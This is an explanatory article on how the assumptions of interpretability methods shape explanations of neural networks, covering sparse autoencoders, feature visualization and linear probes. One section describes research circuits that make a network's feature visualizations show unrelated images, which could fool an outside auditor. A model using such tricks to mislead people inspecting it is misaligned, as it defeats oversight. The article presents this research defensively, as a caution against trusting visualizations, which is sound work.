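# When an explanation of a neural network reflects the method's assumptions and not the network

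## What does it mean for an explanation to come from the method and not the model?

An explanation of a neural network is a simplified description of what the network computes. It can be a list of the words that drove one prediction, a direction inside the network that stands for a concept, or a diagram of the few components that carry out a task. Interpretability methods produce these descriptions, and each method makes some assumptions about the explanation before it examines the network, for instance that only a few words matter. Such an assumption is a *prior*, in a broad sense of the statistical term, and it can come from a penalty, a restricted form, an architecture or an explainer's own knowledge.

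Researchers then gather evidence from the network's outputs and internal states. When this evidence is strong enough to override the prior, researchers using different methods reach the same explanation. Otherwise the explanation depends partly on the prior, but it looks just as definite. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects reports of this from most branches of the field. Its title refers to a brain-imaging study that found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead fish. Several widely used methods return plausible explanations even of networks with random weights.

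### Activation vectors, features and superposition

A neural network processes an input in layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers, the activation vector, which one can picture as a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries. A feature is a property of the input that researchers take the network to represent, such as "this text is in French". Many current methods rest on the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks encode features as directions (or linear subspaces) of this space. In its simplest form, each feature contributes its own direction, multiplied by how strongly the feature is present, and these contributions add up to the activation vector:

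$$h \approx f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \dots + f_d w_d$$

Here $h$ is the activation vector with $m$ entries, $w_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $f_i$ is the feature's value on the current input.

If a network has no more features than dimensions, the features' directions can all be perpendicular, and one can read each feature's value without interference from the others. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions, along directions that overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated this in small toy networks but called it very unclear how far the results carry over to real ones.

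*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), works through the smallest case. A layer with a single number stores two yes-or-no features as $h = f_1 - f_2$. A positive value signals the first feature and a negative value the second. The scheme fails only when both features are present, because they cancel. If each is present independently in one input out of a hundred, both are present in one input out of ten thousand. Three features fit into a plane in a similar way, along directions 120 degrees apart, provided that usually only one is active.

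In the plane with three features, the three directions sum to zero, so adding the same amount to all three feature values leaves the activation vector unchanged. An activation vector equal to $w_1$ therefore fits the feature values (1, 0, 0), (2, 1, 1) and every other triple of the form (1 + c, c, c) equally well. Anyone who reports (1, 0, 0) has assumed that few features are active at once, which may be correct but does not come from the activation vector.

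### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a property, chosen in advance, from activation vectors. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the entries of an activation vector $h$ and compares it with labels, such as "French" and "not French". Success shows that the activations carry enough information to recover the property, but not that the network uses it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that a probe can succeed whether the concept plays a causal role in the network or merely correlates with something that does.

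Dictionary learning dispenses with the labels. It writes each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a learned set, the dictionary, in the hope that the dictionary vectors match the network's feature directions. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network with one hidden layer that learns to reproduce activation vectors:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(Uh + b), \qquad \hat h = Dz + c$$

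The first equation is the encoder. It multiplies the activation vector by a learned matrix $U$, adds a learned offset $b$, and replaces negative results by zero (the ReLU operation). The entries of $z$ are the latents, and there are usually many more of them than $h$ has entries. The second equation is the decoder, which rebuilds the activation vector as a sum of the columns of $D$, the dictionary vectors, each scaled by its latent, plus another offset. Training minimises the following quantity, summed over a large collection of activation vectors:

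$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 norm of the latents, which is the sum of their absolute values, multiplied by a constant $\lambda$ that the researcher sets. Researchers use L1 because the number of active latents, or L0, is what they want to reduce, but it changes in jumps and is harder to optimise. They fix the dictionary vectors at unit length because training could otherwise shrink the latents and lengthen the vectors, lowering the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Raising $\lambda$ leaves fewer latents active and makes the reconstruction worse.

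The researcher also chooses the number of latents. One dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model, has 34 million latents, of which roughly 12 million are ever active. Shi and colleagues note that such figures describe the fitted dictionary, not the number of features in the network.

### Misfit plus penalty

These methods look different, but they share a form with most others. From an allowed class of explanations, choose the one that minimises misfit plus a penalty:

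$$\hat e = \arg\min_{e \in \mathcal{E}} \; \mathrm{misfit}(e, \text{network}) + \lambda \cdot \mathrm{penalty}(e)$$

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) states this form explicitly for LIME, a method that explains single predictions of any classifier. To explain the label on a photograph, LIME divides the picture into patches, greys out random subsets of them and records the classifier's output each time. It then fits a linear model that predicts the output from the patches that remain visible, giving more weight to variants close to the original. The penalty is zero for models that use at most K patches and infinite for all others, so no explanation can use more than K. In one of the paper's image examples, K is 10.

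The class of explanations a method searches may exclude the right one. For example, a classifier that labels sepia-toned pictures as "retro" responds to a tint that covers the whole image, and Ribeiro and colleagues concede that no selection of patches can express that. A large misfit would reveal this failure. But when several explanations in the class fit equally well, the penalty alone determines which one the method returns, and the misfit doesn't reveal this.

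*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* generalises the scheme. It defines an interpretability task by the questions an explanation should answer about the network, the class of admissible explanations, and a measure of error. Circuit discovery, for example, searches for a small part of a network that suffices for some task. The admissible explanations are the network's subgraphs, the question is what the network outputs when everything outside the subgraph is switched off, and the error is the distance between that output and the original. Penalties and other preferences for simplicity are treated as restrictions on the class or as priors over it.

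For the common penalties the word "prior" is exact. Suppose that the observations $y$ equal $X\beta$ plus Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, where $\beta$ is the list of weights to find. Suppose also that each weight has a Laplace prior, a distribution with a sharp peak at zero and density proportional to $\exp(-|\beta_j|/b)$. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of the observations by the prior. The negative logarithm of that product is, up to a constant,

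$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\lVert y - X\beta \rVert_2^2 + \frac{1}{b}\lVert \beta \rVert_1$$

Multiplying through by $2\sigma^2$ gives squared error plus an L1 penalty with $\lambda = 2\sigma^2/b$, the value in *Bayesian Regularization* (2019). The explanation that minimises this sum is therefore the most probable one, given Gaussian noise and a Laplace prior. Park and Casella credit this reading of the L1 penalty to the statistician Robert Tibshirani, who introduced it in 1996. The same steps with a Gaussian prior of variance $\tau^2$ give a squared penalty with $\lambda = \sigma^2/\tau^2$. *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* (2026) describes the squared penalty as assuming that "every coefficient is a priori centred at zero". Excluding an explanation from the class amounts to giving it prior probability zero.

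In a sparse autoencoder, the activation vector takes the place of $y$ and the latents take the place of $\beta$. The L1 term expresses the assumption that most latents are close to zero on most inputs. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that an encoder consisting of a single linear map followed by a fixed nonlinearity can produce only some of the possible sparse codes. The encoder's architecture therefore adds another assumption, because it restricts the search even before the penalty is applied.

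The Bayesian reading has limits, because a researcher can use an L1 penalty without believing that the weights follow a Laplace distribution. *Sparsity and the Bayesian Perspective* (2013) points out that the most probable solutions do not, as a group, follow the prior that produced them, and that an incorrect prior does not necessarily lead to a wrong solution. The penalty still ranks the explanations before any data arrive, and that ranking determines which one is chosen when several fit the data equally well.

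### A network with a duplicated input

A network with two inputs makes the tie visible. It computes $2x_1$ and ignores $x_2$. In all the available data, however, the two inputs are equal. A researcher who cannot see inside looks for an explanation of the form $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$. On an input where both values are $t$, the network outputs $2t$ and the explanation predicts $(w_1 + w_2)t$. The total squared error is therefore

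$$(2 - w_1 - w_2)^2 \, S$$

where $S$ is the sum of all the $t^2$. It vanishes for every pair of weights that sum to 2.

| Weights | Prediction at (1, 1) | Sum of squares | L1 | Non-zero weights | Prediction at (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| (2, 0) | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| (0, 2) | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| (3, −1) | 2 | 10 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

A small squared penalty selects (1, 1), and the researcher concludes that the network uses both inputs equally. A rule that minimises the number of non-zero weights returns (2, 0) or (0, 2), and the researcher concludes that the network uses only one input but cannot tell which. The L1 penalty does not distinguish between the first three rows. *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net* (Zou and Hastie, 2005) proves in general that when two inputs are identical, any strictly convex penalty, such as the squared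 one, gives them equal weights, while the L1 penalty is the same for any split of a fixed total into weights of the same sign. Breheny's lecture notes give a numerical example in which adding a squared term to the L1 penalty reduces a whole line of solutions to one equal split, even though the added term contains no information about which input matters.

More data of the same kind do not help. With a squared penalty of strength $\lambda$, both weights come out as $2S/(2S + \lambda)$, which approaches 1 as the data accumulate, and the researcher grows more confident in the wrong answer. In Bayesian terms, a Gaussian prior makes the sum and the difference of the two weights independent, and the error depends only on the sum, so more data never change the probability distribution the researcher chose for the difference. In this example, the weights' sum of 2 comes from the network, but the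 method determines how that sum is split between them.

For the input (1, 0), the network outputs 2, which only the second row predicts. A single such observation is more informative than a million of the others. With one data point at (1, 1), one at (1, 0), and a squared penalty with $\lambda = 0.01$, the best weights are about (1.98, 0.02), although the prior still favors an equal split.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a similar example in which the assumption is harder to spot. The function returns $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$, and the two inputs are either both 0 or both 1, with equal probability. The paper explains the function with Shapley values, a rule from game theory that reveals the inputs one at a time, in every order, and credits each with the average change it brings to the expected output. The researcher has to choose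 how to fill in the inputs that are still hidden. If the researcher fills in a hidden $x_1$ with values that accompany the visible $x_2$ in the data, revealing that $x_2$ is 1 raises the expected output from ½ to 1, and the unused input receives a credit of ¼, as much as the used one. If the researcher instead draws the hidden value without regard to $x_2$, the unused input receives zero and $x_1$ receives the full ½.

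Janzing and colleagues defend the latter choice because it corresponds to an intervention, which sets one input by hand and leaves the rest at their usual distribution. This requires evaluating the function at (1, 0) and (0, 1), which never occur in the data. A critic could call a network's behaviour on such impossible inputs irrelevant, but without them the question of whether the function uses $x_1$ or $x_2$ has no answer, because the two are always equal in the data.

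### Why methods need priors

Dropping the penalty moves the prior from the formula into the algorithm, where readers are less likely to notice it. Without the penalty, the example has a line of solutions, but a program still returns only one point on it. Gradient descent, which repeatedly moves all the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest, goes from (0, 0) straight to (1, 1), the same answer the squared penalty gave. A program that optimises one weight at a time stops at (2, 0) or (0, 2), depending on which weight it adjusts first.

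Removing the restriction on the class of explanations works worse, because the explanation with the smallest misfit is then a complete copy of the network, which fits perfectly but explains nothing. Ribeiro and colleagues justify limiting the number of weights partly on the grounds that no reader can follow a prediction that depends on hundreds of contributions.

A researcher could report the whole line of solutions, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends when the evidence does not single out one explanation. Alternatively, the researcher could run more tests on the network, such as the input (1, 0). If at least one explanation in the class matches the network exactly on every test, further tests can only shrink the set of explanations that fit. In a large network, though, nobody knows beforehand which tests will separate the candidates.

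A prior does no harm where it matches the network. If the network had computed $x_1 + x_2$, the squared penalty would have found the correct weights from the same data, and the fewest-weights rule would have been wrong. A preference for few active features gives the right reading of the three-feature plane whenever the network activates only one feature at a time. Hindupur and colleagues argue that sparse autoencoders also work to the extent that their assumptions match how the network arranges its concepts. They connect this to earlier results on disentanglement, the attempt to recover the independent factors behind a dataset, which succeeds only with assumptions that match the structure of the data.

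Preferring the simplest explanation is also an assumption of the method, and it can favour an incomplete explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a network that copies its input X, either 0 or 1, into two internal nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if at least one of them is 1. A candidate circuit is a set of nodes thought to matter, and the standard check sets the remaining nodes to 0 and compares outputs. A alone passes, B alone passes, and so do both together. Choosing the smallest circuit rules out the pair, which is the only complete description, and gives no basis for choosing between A and B, because they are interchangeable in the network. Intervening on the nodes again settles the question. When A is set to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0. Doing the same to B rules out the circuit with only A, leaving the pair.

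### The null test, the planted test and the prior-variation test

Interventions question the network directly. Researchers also have three ways of examining the method.

A *null test* runs the method on a system that lacks the mechanism in question, most often a copy of the network with random weights. If the method finds as much in that system as in the trained network, the result is not evidence that training produced the mechanism. Using B random copies turns the comparison into a significance test. The p-value is one plus the number of copies that score at least as high as the real network, divided by B + 1, so twenty copies can give a p-value as low as 0.048.

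What a null test can show depends on what the randomisation destroys. A random network still receives real sentences or images, so a probe may succeed on it because the property is easy to read from the input. The failed test then shows that the probe's score does not measure what training added, not that the trained network lacks the information. Other null tests are narrower, such as resetting a single block of the network or shuffling the labels. Passing a null test is also weak support for a method's explanations. The squared penalty in the duplicated-input example passes because it correctly returns (0, 0) for a network that always outputs zero, but its answer of (1, 1) in that example is still wrong.

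In a *planted test*, the researcher generates data from known features, or builds a known mechanism into a network, and checks whether the method recovers what was planted. This is the only one of the three tests that measures correctness directly, and it can expose a method that reconstructs its data well but misses the features that generated them. The result holds for the kind of structure that the researcher planted. For example, the squared penalty works perfectly if the planted weights are (1, 1) and fails if they are (2, 0). Shi and colleagues argue that applying a result from a synthetic benchmark to a trained network requires knowing how that network's features behave, which the method was supposed to discover. Failure on easy planted data is therefore more informative than success, particularly when the data satisfy the method's own assumptions.

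A *prior-variation test* keeps the network fixed and changes the method's assumptions, for example by swapping one penalty or architecture for another. A finding that changes as a result depends on those assumptions. In the duplicated-input example, changing the penalty moves the split between the weights from (1, 1) to (2, 0), while the sum stays at 2. This shows, without knowing the true answer, that the data determine the sum but leave the split open. The test does not show which split is right. Agreement between methods is also weak evidence if they share an assumption, as the explanations in the table do, since all of them are linear. If the inputs took only the values 0 and 1, a network that computed $2x_1^2$ would produce the same data as one that computed $2x_1$, and no change of penalty would reveal the square.

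## How much of a feature visualization comes from its smoothness prior?

Feature visualization explains part of an image network by producing an image that strongly activates it. The part is often a unit, which is either a single neuron or a channel (a group of neurons that apply the same filter at every position in the image), but it can also be a latent of a sparse autoencoder or the score of an output class. The standard technique, activation maximization, starts from random noise. It computes how changing each pixel would affect the unit's activation, adjusts all the pixels slightly to raise it, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times while the network's weights stay fixed.

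*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) describes the raw result as an image "full of noise and nonsensical high-frequency patterns", in which brightness changes sharply from one pixel to the next. Olah and colleagues do not fully understand why these patterns form, but they point to layers that skip or pool pixels, which leave a checkerboard in the gradient. They also see a close link to adversarial examples, images with small changes that make a network misclassify them. The noise does excite the unit, so it is a fact about the network. Researchers suppress it because they want to know what excites the unit in ordinary photographs.

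The simplest way to do so is to subtract a penalty for roughness:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; s(x) - \lambda R(x)$$

Here $s(x)$ is the unit's activation on the picture $x$, and $R(x)$ measures how rough the picture is. The objective has the same misfit-plus-penalty form as before, but with high activation in place of low misfit. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the penalty as a prior over pictures, proportional to $\exp(-\lambda R(x))$.

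### A unit with three pixels

Suppose a unit receives three pixels in a row and has weights (2, −1, 2). Each pixel lies between −1 (black) and 1 (white). A bright centre inhibits the unit, so the most exciting picture is (1, −1, 1), with a dark centre and an activation of 5. A total variation penalty charges λ times the summed absolute differences between neighbours, and the program now maximises

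$$2x_1 - x_2 + 2x_3 - \lambda\left(|x_1 - x_2| + |x_2 - x_3|\right)$$

As long as λ is below 2, brightening an outer pixel gains more activation than it can cost in penalty, so both outer pixels go to 1. The objective then depends only on the centre:

$$4 - 2\lambda + (2\lambda - 1)\,x_2$$

Below λ = 0.5 the slope is negative and the centre goes to −1. Above λ = 0.5 the slope is positive, and the program returns a uniform bright patch with an activation of 3. The patch does not reveal the inhibition, because a unit with weights (2, 1, 2), which a bright centre excites, produces the same patch. At λ = 1, every unit with weights (2, w, 2) produces it if w is above −2.

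The form of the penalty matters as well as its strength. If the program squares the differences, the centre settles at 1 − 1/(4λ) for any λ above 1/8, so it brightens gradually as λ increases but always stays darker than its neighbours.

| λ | Centre, absolute differences | Activation | Centre, squared differences | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 5 | −1 | 5 |
| 0.25 | −1 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
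| 0.5 | any value (tie) | 3 to 5 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.75 | 3.25 |

The outer pixels are bright in every row, which reflects the unit's weights. The shade of the centre depends on the researcher's choice of penalty. The researcher could test this by darkening the centre of the patch by hand, which raises the activation from 3 to 5. The penalty cannot distinguish the dark centre from noise, because a dark pixel between two bright ones is also a high-frequency pattern.

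### Remedies from weak to strong

Olah and colleagues order the remedies by how strongly they constrain the picture, from no constraint to a search through real photographs. Frequency penalties are among the weaker ones. One is total variation. Another is blurring the picture after every step, which is equivalent to a squared penalty that grows with frequency. Both remove noise but also suppress genuine edges. A bilateral filter reduces this loss somewhat because it blurs flat areas and spares edges.

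Another remedy shifts, rotates or rescales the picture slightly at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes build up. Olah and colleagues rotated pictures by up to 5 degrees and shifted them by up to 16 pixels. This works well against fine noise. If stripes are one pixel wide, a one-pixel shift swaps dark and light, so their effects cancel on average. But the remedy assumes that small movements do not matter to the unit, and it would also remove the stripes if the unit really did respond to them at one exact position.

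Decorrelated parameterisation changes the search instead of the objective. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to have similar values, so Olah and colleagues describe the picture by its frequencies, rescaled so that each carries equal energy in typical images. They also separate the correlated colour channels. The program then makes smooth changes quickly and adds fine detail slowly. In the three-pixel example, the gradient (2, −1, 2) is the sum of a uniform part, (1, 1, 1), and a detail part, (1, −2, 1). Slowing the detail part to a quarter gives a first step in the direction (1.25, 0.5, 1.25), which brightens the centre even though a brighter centre lowers the activation.

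With enough steps, such a search could still find the dark centre. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether their version only speeds up the search or also changes where it ends. Their pictures were still improving when they stopped the search, and the method reduced high frequencies even without any other remedy. As with gradient descent in the duplicated-input example, part of the prior is in the algorithm and does not appear in a penalty term.

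These remedies worked on older networks but fail on many newer ones. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) therefore introduces MACO, a method that fixes how much of each frequency the picture contains at the average over ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. MACO optimises only the phases, which determine where the light and dark parts of each wave fall. The overall amount of fine detail is the same for every unit, so a reader can't learn anything about a particular unit from it. Fel and colleagues concede that an informative picture may sometimes need to depart from these averages.

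They also measured how much activation is lost by making the pictures look natural. On one vision network, they removed MACO's transparency mask, random cropping and noise, one after another. The pictures' class score rose from 5.1 to 11.7, but they looked less like photographs of the class. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) makes pictures more like photographs by matching the distribution of their internal features to that of real images.

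The strongest priors are generative models, networks trained to produce realistic images. In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) kept such a generator fixed and searched for an input code whose output image strongly activated a chosen unit. This excludes any image the generator cannot produce, including most noise. Nguyen and colleagues argue that if the image for a "lawn mower" unit contains grass, one can be more confident that the unit has learned to use grass. But the generator can also add context, and one trained on photographs might include grass because lawn mowers usually stand on it. Erasing the grass and measuring the activation again would help show whether the unit responds to it.

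Offert (2017), in *"I know it when I see it"*, calls regularisation a "pre-interpretation", because it expresses the network's internal states in terms of natural images before anyone looks at them. Offert discusses how Gabriel Goh applied the generator method to Yahoo's pornography classifier. The "least pornographic" pictures showed hills and streams, which Goh attributed to the negative examples in the classifier's training. That may be right, but a generator of natural images could also have favoured landscapes, and we can't distinguish between the two explanations using pictures from a single generator.

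### Which parts survive a change of prior?

Nguyen and colleagues tested this concern by training three networks on images with known alterations. Each network was trained on 1,000 ordinary ImageNet classes and 1,000 altered copies of them. The altered photographs were cut into quarters and shuffled for the first network, had their colour channels swapped for the second, and were blurred for the third. Pictures generated for the altered classes showed cut-up objects, wrong colours and washed-out detail, while pictures for the ordinary classes often looked coherent and sharp. The same generator produced all the pictures, so the difference must come from the networks.

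This shows that what a network has learned can override the generator's biases when the two differ strongly. The generator may still add something to pictures of ordinary classes, where its biases match the network's training data. The method worked best on networks with the same architecture as the one whose features the generator was trained to turn back into images. A poor picture may therefore come from a mismatch between the network and the generator, although Nguyen and colleagues mention greater network depth as another possible cause.

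Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, varied the prior by using the same neuron or network unit to guide two image generators. DeePSim, the type of generator Nguyen and colleagues had used, mostly produces textures without whole objects, while BigGAN produces realistic objects even when it is used to reconstruct pictures of something else. Most of the experiments used neurons in the visual cortex of macaques, with firing rates in place of a unit's activation.

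For one recording site in a higher visual area, DeePSim produced a brown curved surface and BigGAN produced a bird-like creature on grass. The two pictures evoked similar firing rates, and both contained a curved edge, which in the bird was its neck. A researcher with only BigGAN might have reported a bird detector. Wang and Ponce also mapped which regions of the pictures best predicted the firing. The maps from the two generators had a median correlation of 0.13 for the same site and about 0 for different sites. This agreement is real but weak, so much of each picture depended on the generator. In artificial networks, too, two pictures from one unit resembled each other more than pictures from different units did.

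Zhou and colleagues use a diffusion model as the prior. Such a model turns noise into a picture in many small steps, and at each step their method nudges the picture in the direction that raises a latent's activation. They derive the target from a simple requirement: among all distributions of pictures that reach a given average activation, choose the one closest to natural images. Measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another, the answer is

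$$q(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{\beta s(x)}$$

where $p$ is the distribution of natural images and β grows with the required activation. The method draws varied samples from $q$ instead of returning a single extreme picture. The logarithm of $q$ is $\log p(x) + \beta s(x)$ plus a constant, so the image model stands where the smoothness penalty stood before. If it rates the uniform three-pixel patch as 100 times more probable than the patch with a dark centre, the dark centre becomes the likelier sample only when $e^{2\beta}$ exceeds 100, which requires β above about 2.3.

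In one experiment, Zhou and colleagues added a second score for how well the picture matched a fixed text prompt, and increased its influence. The content of the pictures changed markedly, but the latent's activation stayed between about 16 and 18. They use this result to criticise methods that guide a generator with text or class labels, but it applies to image priors too. If very different pictures excite a latent about equally, something other than the latent determines which one the researcher sees.

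Repeating the search from new starting points does not remove this dependence. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) applies activation maximization to the inside of a diffusion model. For one latent, the most activating dataset images had no visible theme, but optimisation produced diagonal compositions from every random start. The diagonals are therefore unlikely to be an accident of the starting noise, but they could still come from something the runs shared, such as their regularisation. A more direct check would be to darken or rotate the diagonals in real images and see how the latent's activation changes.

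### When the picture has nothing to do with the unit

A visualization can mislead even when its prior is weak. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks whose visualizations are unrelated to how they process photographs. Their first construction is a circuit of six units inside Inception-V1, an image classifier. Unit F responds to feathers and unit D to donuts. Unit E is a small classifier that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a picture from activation maximization. The other three units combine them, using a constant $k$ larger than any activation:

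$$B = \mathrm{ReLU}(D - kE), \qquad C = \mathrm{ReLU}(F - k(1 - E)), \qquad A = B + C$$

On a photograph, E is 1, so B is 0 and A equals F. During visualization, E is 0, so C is 0 and A equals D. Unit A therefore responds to feathers in photographs, while its visualization shows a donut. The two kinds of input are easy to distinguish because the search starts from noise and never comes close to a photograph. E classified 99.49% of held-out images correctly.

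Geirhos and colleagues copied the circuit across the whole last layer so that every unit produced another unit's visualization. The network's top-1 accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.146% to 68.744%. They also made a visualization show the Mona Lisa by replacing D with a filter that contained the painting.

Geirhos and colleagues' second construction needs no separate classifier. It relies on the fact that visualizations usually drive units far beyond the activations that photographs produce. They added "silent units" to ResNet-50, another image classifier. A strongly negative offset keeps these units at zero on natural images, but the larger activations during visualization let them dominate. The visualizations of all 512 units in one layer then looked nearly the same, and the network's accuracy did not change.

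Both tricks require access to the weights, and most developers have no reason to sabotage their own visualizations. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge this and present the circuits mainly as a proof of concept. They add that a specific trick is easy to detect once people know about it, and that units D and F still have their original visualizations. The threat is more realistic when an outside auditor examines a network from a company with something to hide.

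To find out whether ordinary networks have a similar problem, Geirhos and colleagues compared how an unmodified Inception-V1 processes photographs and visualizations. Earlier researchers had tested saliency maps, which highlight the pixels behind a prediction, by randomising the network's weights, but feature visualization had no comparable check. For each layer, Geirhos and colleagues correlated the activations from photographs of a class with those from visualizations of the same class. They scaled the result so that 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The visualizations scored close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers. In these layers, a picture made to excite the "cat" unit was no more similar to a cat photograph than a photograph of a pizza was. The similarity rose only in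 the last third.

Showing the network unfamiliar images does not by itself explain the gap. Photographs of objects outside ImageNet's classes still resembled others of their own kind more than visualizations resembled photographs, except in the last few layers. The experiment covers one older network, ten classes and the 2017 method, so newer methods might do better. But a high score would not guarantee that a visualization is correct. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds only to grass but whose visualization shows a realistic cow on grass. That visualization would pass the check, and a strong natural-image prior is well suited to producing such a picture.

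### What a maximum can reveal

Geirhos and colleagues also prove a limit that holds even if the search is perfect. Suppose a visualization gives the viewer the inputs at which a function $f$ is largest and smallest, together with its values there, and the viewer wants to predict $f$ on other inputs. Always guessing the midpoint between the two values is never wrong by more than half the range. For several broad classes of functions, including all neural networks, no rule for reading visualizations can guarantee a smaller error. For every function in such a class and every rule, another function in the class has the same visualization, and the rule is wrong about it by at least half the range somewhere.

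The proof uses two simple functions that both equal 0 at input 0 and 1 at input 1. One stays at 0 until the halfway point and then rises, while the other reaches 1 by the halfway point and stays there. At that point one function equals 0 and the other equals 1, so any single prediction is off by at least half the range for one of them.

Linear functions of several inputs have the same problem. The three-pixel unit with weights (2, −1, 2) is largest at (1, −1, 1), where its value is 5, and smallest at (−1, 1, −1), where its value is −5. A unit with weights (1, −3, 1) has the same maximum and minimum at the same inputs. On the uniform bright patch, the first unit gives 3 and the second gives −1, so a reader can't tell from the visualization whether the patch's value is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Among the function classes Geirhos and colleagues examined, visualization fully determines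 the function only for constant functions and straight lines in one input. If a function is known to change slowly enough, a reader can use the visualization to judge whether a value is closer to the maximum or the minimum, but not to find the exact value.

This worst-case result shows that each class contains misleading functions. Geirhos and colleagues leave open how often training produces them. Trained networks might be more regular than the theorem assumes, which could let people read visualizations correctly most of the time.

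### Do the pictures help people?

Experiments on whether feature visualizations help people understand units have had mixed results. Geirhos and colleagues summarise two such experiments, run by overlapping teams. Borowski and colleagues (2021) showed participants visualizations made to maximise or minimise a unit's activation, then asked which of two photographs would activate it strongly. Participants did better than chance, but real photographs that strongly activate the unit helped them more. The task was also fairly easy, because one photograph produced an extremely high activation and the other an extremely low one. Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) found no evidence that visualizations gave people a better causal understanding of units than simple alternatives did.

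Fel and colleagues asked 174 participants which of two copies of a photograph, each with a square covering a different part, would excite an output unit more. Participants who saw MACO visualizations chose correctly more often than those who saw visualizations made with the 2017 method. Those who saw the 2017 visualizations did not differ significantly from participants who saw none. A stronger image prior can therefore help people make correct predictions, at least for output classes, whose meaning is already known.

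The evidence for diffusion priors is weaker. Zhou and colleagues asked four people and two language models to rate pictures of 100 latents from 1 to 4 for how clearly they showed a shared concept. The people gave the diffusion method an average of 2.92 and MACO 1.92, although both methods' pictures activated the latents to a similar degree. But the study did not test whether raters could predict how the latents would respond to new images, and a model trained to produce realistic pictures should make a concept look clearer whether or not it is the right one. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their prior may favour natural-looking explanations and miss unnatural patterns that matter to the network. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualizations to form hypotheses about a unit, not to confirm them, and combining visualizations with other methods such as real images.

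## Does finding linear structure show that the network uses it?

Linear probes, sparse autoencoders and steering vectors (directions that a researcher adds to an activation vector to change the output) are all based on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent features as directions or linear subspaces. These methods can't find a feature that a network encodes in some other way. They can also find directions that the network doesn't use in its computation.

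### Versions of the hypothesis

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several claims that share the name. The strong version is that a network represents every feature it uses as a direction, while the weak version is that it represents some features this way. Park and colleagues (2024) proposed a version for pairs of words that differ in one concept, such as "king" and "queen". In their version, the differences within such pairs should all lie in one subspace, a linear probe should be able to measure the concept, and adding a vector should change it.

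The strong version has known exceptions. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols. In these networks, the direction of a vector encodes which symbol occurred, and its order of magnitude encodes the symbol's position. Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model that nonlinearly encodes a variable shown to have a causal role.

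The main theoretical argument for linear codes comes from the architecture of transformers, the networks behind most language models. Each layer reads a shared vector, computes something from it and adds the result back:

$$h_L = h_0 + o_1 + o_2 + \dots + o_L$$

Apart from a rescaling step, reading starts with a matrix multiplication, so each number a layer computes first is a weighted sum $r \cdot h$. If an earlier layer has added a feature value $f$ along direction $w$, the later layer receives $f\,(r \cdot w)$ plus whatever the other contributions add. After the last layer, the network multiplies the vector by a matrix with one row $u$ per word and turns the results into probabilities. The log-odds between two words $a$ and $b$ are therefore

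$$\log \frac{p(a)}{p(b)} = h_L \cdot (u_a - u_b)$$

The network computes its next-word scores by multiplying the last activation vector by an output matrix, so the difference between the scores for "king" and "queen" is exactly a linear function of that vector. *Logit lens* experiments apply the same matrix to earlier layers and get something close to next-word predictions. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) points out that such results describe linear structure without explaining it, and offers a theory that the structure results from architectural constraints.

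The argument shows that linear codes take little computation to decode, but not that networks must use them. A layer applies a nonlinear function after the first multiplication, and this function can decode a curved arrangement too. Lee and colleagues also point out that the existing proofs cover only the last layer, while experiments find the clearest linear structure in the middle of the network. It is unclear why the structure is clearest there.

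### What a linear probe measures

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding one neuron to a language model. The neuron equals −1 when the subject of a sentence is masculine and 1 when it is feminine. A probe can read gender from the neuron perfectly, but the neuron never affects the model's output because it has no outgoing connections.

A probe's score also does not show how much a property influences the activations. In *Beyond Decodability* (2026), a probe on the speech model wav2vec2-base identified the speaker with 94.5% balanced accuracy and the speech sounds with only 70.3%, but the higher score does not mean that the speaker's identity influences the activations more.

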